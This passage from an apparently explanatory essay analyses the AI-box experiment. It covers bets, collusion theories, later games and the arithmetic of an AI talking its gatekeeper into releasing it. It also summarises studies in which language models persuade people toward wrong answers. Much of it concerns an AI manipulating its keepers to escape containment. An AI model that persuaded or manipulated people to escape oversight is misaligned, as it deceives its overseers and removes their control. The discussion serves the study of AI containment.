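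Others thought the money games were more realistic, because a real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than money. One said the ordinary game differed seriously from any future case of an AI in a box, where the stakes "would be pretty damn high". Another thought the losses suggested that people can mostly resist Yudkowsky's persuasion as soon as they feel a bit of real fear.

But a gatekeeper fears an AI only while believing it is dangerous, and a persuasive AI would try to change that belief. A gatekeeper with a bet would still owe $5,000 for letting the AI out, even if convinced it was safe. As other readers pointed out, a real gatekeeper would also have something to gain, because a friendly AI could be enormously valuable. Yudkowsky's rules barred him from offering any real reward, so a bet gave the gatekeeper a real reason to refuse and no real reason to agree. The losses are therefore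 weaker evidence about real boxes than they first appear.

The builders of a real AI could imitate the bet by paying gatekeepers to refuse to let it out, which might well make the gatekeepers harder to persuade. But it would also make them refuse to release a safe AI, and under the plan Yudkowsky was attacking in 2002, the builders talk to the AI to find out whether it is safe.

### Were the wins staged?

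Because the games were secret, people could suspect that Yudkowsky had arranged his wins. In the comments on the 2008 essay, Ron Garret wrote that if he were the AI player, he would tell the gatekeeper that they both knew the whole thing was fake, send him $500, and promise another $500 if he said he had let the AI out. Garret thought this was by far the most probable explanation. A gatekeeper who would get only $10 for keeping the AI in would have had little financial reason to turn down the offer.

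Shulman answered the charge of collusion in another LessWrong discussion. He argued that if Yudkowsky had won by collusion, he would have known that he couldn't really persuade anyone, and he wouldn't have gone on to play two games for large stakes and lose them. The argument would be stronger if Yudkowsky had clearly risked his own money. On the terms he described, a fraud could have played for $5,000 while risking only his time and reputation. But a fraud would then have had good reason to keep quiet about losing, and Yudkowsky announced it himself.

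A milder suspicion, raised by a reader called Silas, is harder to rule out. He guessed that the AI player steps outside the story and argues that a reported escape would get people interested in AI and its dangers. A gatekeeper who cared about that might give up $10 for it but refuse to give up $5,000, which would produce something like Yudkowsky's record. Wallace's assurance about cheap tricks didn't satisfy Silas, who couldn't tell what Wallace would count as one. Shulman's defeat doesn't rule this out either, because someone indifferent to the money could give up a large sum as easily as a small one.

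Garret found this theory compelling and thought the rules allowed such an argument. He then signed up to play the AI himself, with an idea he said would stop working if he revealed it. He lost, though he thought he had put up a good fight.

The losses count heavily against the idea that Yudkowsky was almost irresistibly persuasive. One Something Awful poster had wondered whether he was an evil genius with "creepy mind-control powers", but Wallace heard him out and never came close to giving in. Shulman concluded that the games showed something, but not that Yudkowsky was inhumanly persuasive or that boxing wouldn't work.

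### A person can sometimes do it

Despite his two losses, Yudkowsky won three games, and other AI players have also won. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch (2024) describes playing by text from a separate room against a housemate called Ra. They set no stake, because datawitch was a well-off software engineer to whom $20 meant nothing, and a sum large enough to matter would have been too much for Ra. datawitch couldn't imagine losing to someone of roughly equal ability, but gave in after about four hours and found the game as exhausting as "a social marathon".

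Without a bet, datawitch lacked the financial motive that Shulman thinks protects a gatekeeper. But datawitch had told a few friends about the game and agreed to post about it afterwards, and so had some reputation to lose.

Several commenters were sure they would have held out. One offered to play gatekeeper and stake ten times as much as the AI player, from $10,000 against $1,000 up to $100,000 against $10,000. An AI player with a better than 1 in 11 chance of winning would profit on average. Another commenter, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered whether gatekeepers bother to report wins they expected. If they often don't, the published games make the AI player's chances look better than they are.

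Even a small chance that an AI will talk its way out may be too much for someone relying on a box. In the discussion about collusion, another commenter told Shulman that it didn't matter much whether Yudkowsky could win most of the time, because an AI needs only one way out. If it has a 1% chance of talking its keeper into disabling the other protections, improving those protections can't raise security above 99%. Suppose the hardware and software fail 5% of the time and the gatekeeper fails 1% of the time, independently. The AI then stays contained about 94% of the time (0.95 × 0.99). Perfect hardware and software would raise that only to 99%.

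Shulman had let the AI out himself but still favoured boxing where it made sense. He replied that other measures could make an escape attempt less likely. If they prevent nine attempts out of ten, a gatekeeper who would fail 1% of the time lets the AI escape only 0.1% of the time, and the ceiling rises to 99.9%. He gave the example of a prisoner with a 1% chance of escaping, who wouldn't obviously try if the penalty for failure were death.

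The commenter objected that many prisoners do try to escape when their circumstances are bad enough, and mentioned a man who had escaped from a North Korean prison camp. An AI wouldn't have to love risk to take a 1% chance of escape if that were its best option. Shulman answered that its builders should try to make staying in the box "fairly good". Suppose an AI values freedom at 100 and its punishment for a failed escape at 0. An attempt with a 1% chance of success is then worth 1 to it on average, so it should stay if it values life in the box at more than 1. This works only if the builders know roughly what the AI values and the AI reasons in this way.

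Both calculations also cover only one opportunity to escape. If an AI has 100 separate conversations with a 1% chance of escape in each, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. If the chance in each is 0.1%, the total is just under 10%. Shulman's precautions would make a large difference, but the commenter is right that some risk remains. Yudkowsky's losses hardly affect this argument, which would still apply if he had won only one game in fifty.

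### Does paying people to be right protect them?

Researchers have since tested how well language models persuade people with a financial reason to be careful. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded them for accuracy. Of these, 180 worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

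Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1% when Claude did. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude recommended it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. They would have made many of those mistakes anyway, since those working alone were wrong about 30% of the time.

The quiz takers also grew warier of Claude. Its lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. After people stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often.

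The reward didn't make people immune to persuasion, but it differed from a gatekeeper's bet. A gatekeeper can protect the money by rejecting everything, while a quiz taker who rejected all advice would have lost money whenever the advice was good, and so had a reason to consider it. The quiz takers also hadn't resolved in advance to refuse, and they exchanged only a couple of messages per question with their persuader.

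A second study included role-play, as the AI-box game does. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) told people which outcomes to value and had them choose among three policy proposals. Participants could earn $1 by choosing the proposal that best fit those values. A persuader who knew more about the proposals tried to steer them to a different one by revealing some facts and leaving out others. When persuaders had to work out the other person's values, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded in 51% of 43 games and human persuaders in 34% of 44. With so few games, that difference could easily be due to chance.

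Moore and colleagues also tried o3 on a simple program that changed its choice only when new facts served its assigned values, and o3 succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 29% for humans. o3 apparently did better against people because they respond to rhetoric or volunteer useful information about themselves. A gatekeeper who has decided to ignore every argument may be more like the program.

People didn't put up their own money in either of these studies. The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* came a little closer, because agreeing cost the listeners money. They could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, talking to the model Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. But £1 is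 far less than $5,000, and the listeners hadn't set out to keep it.
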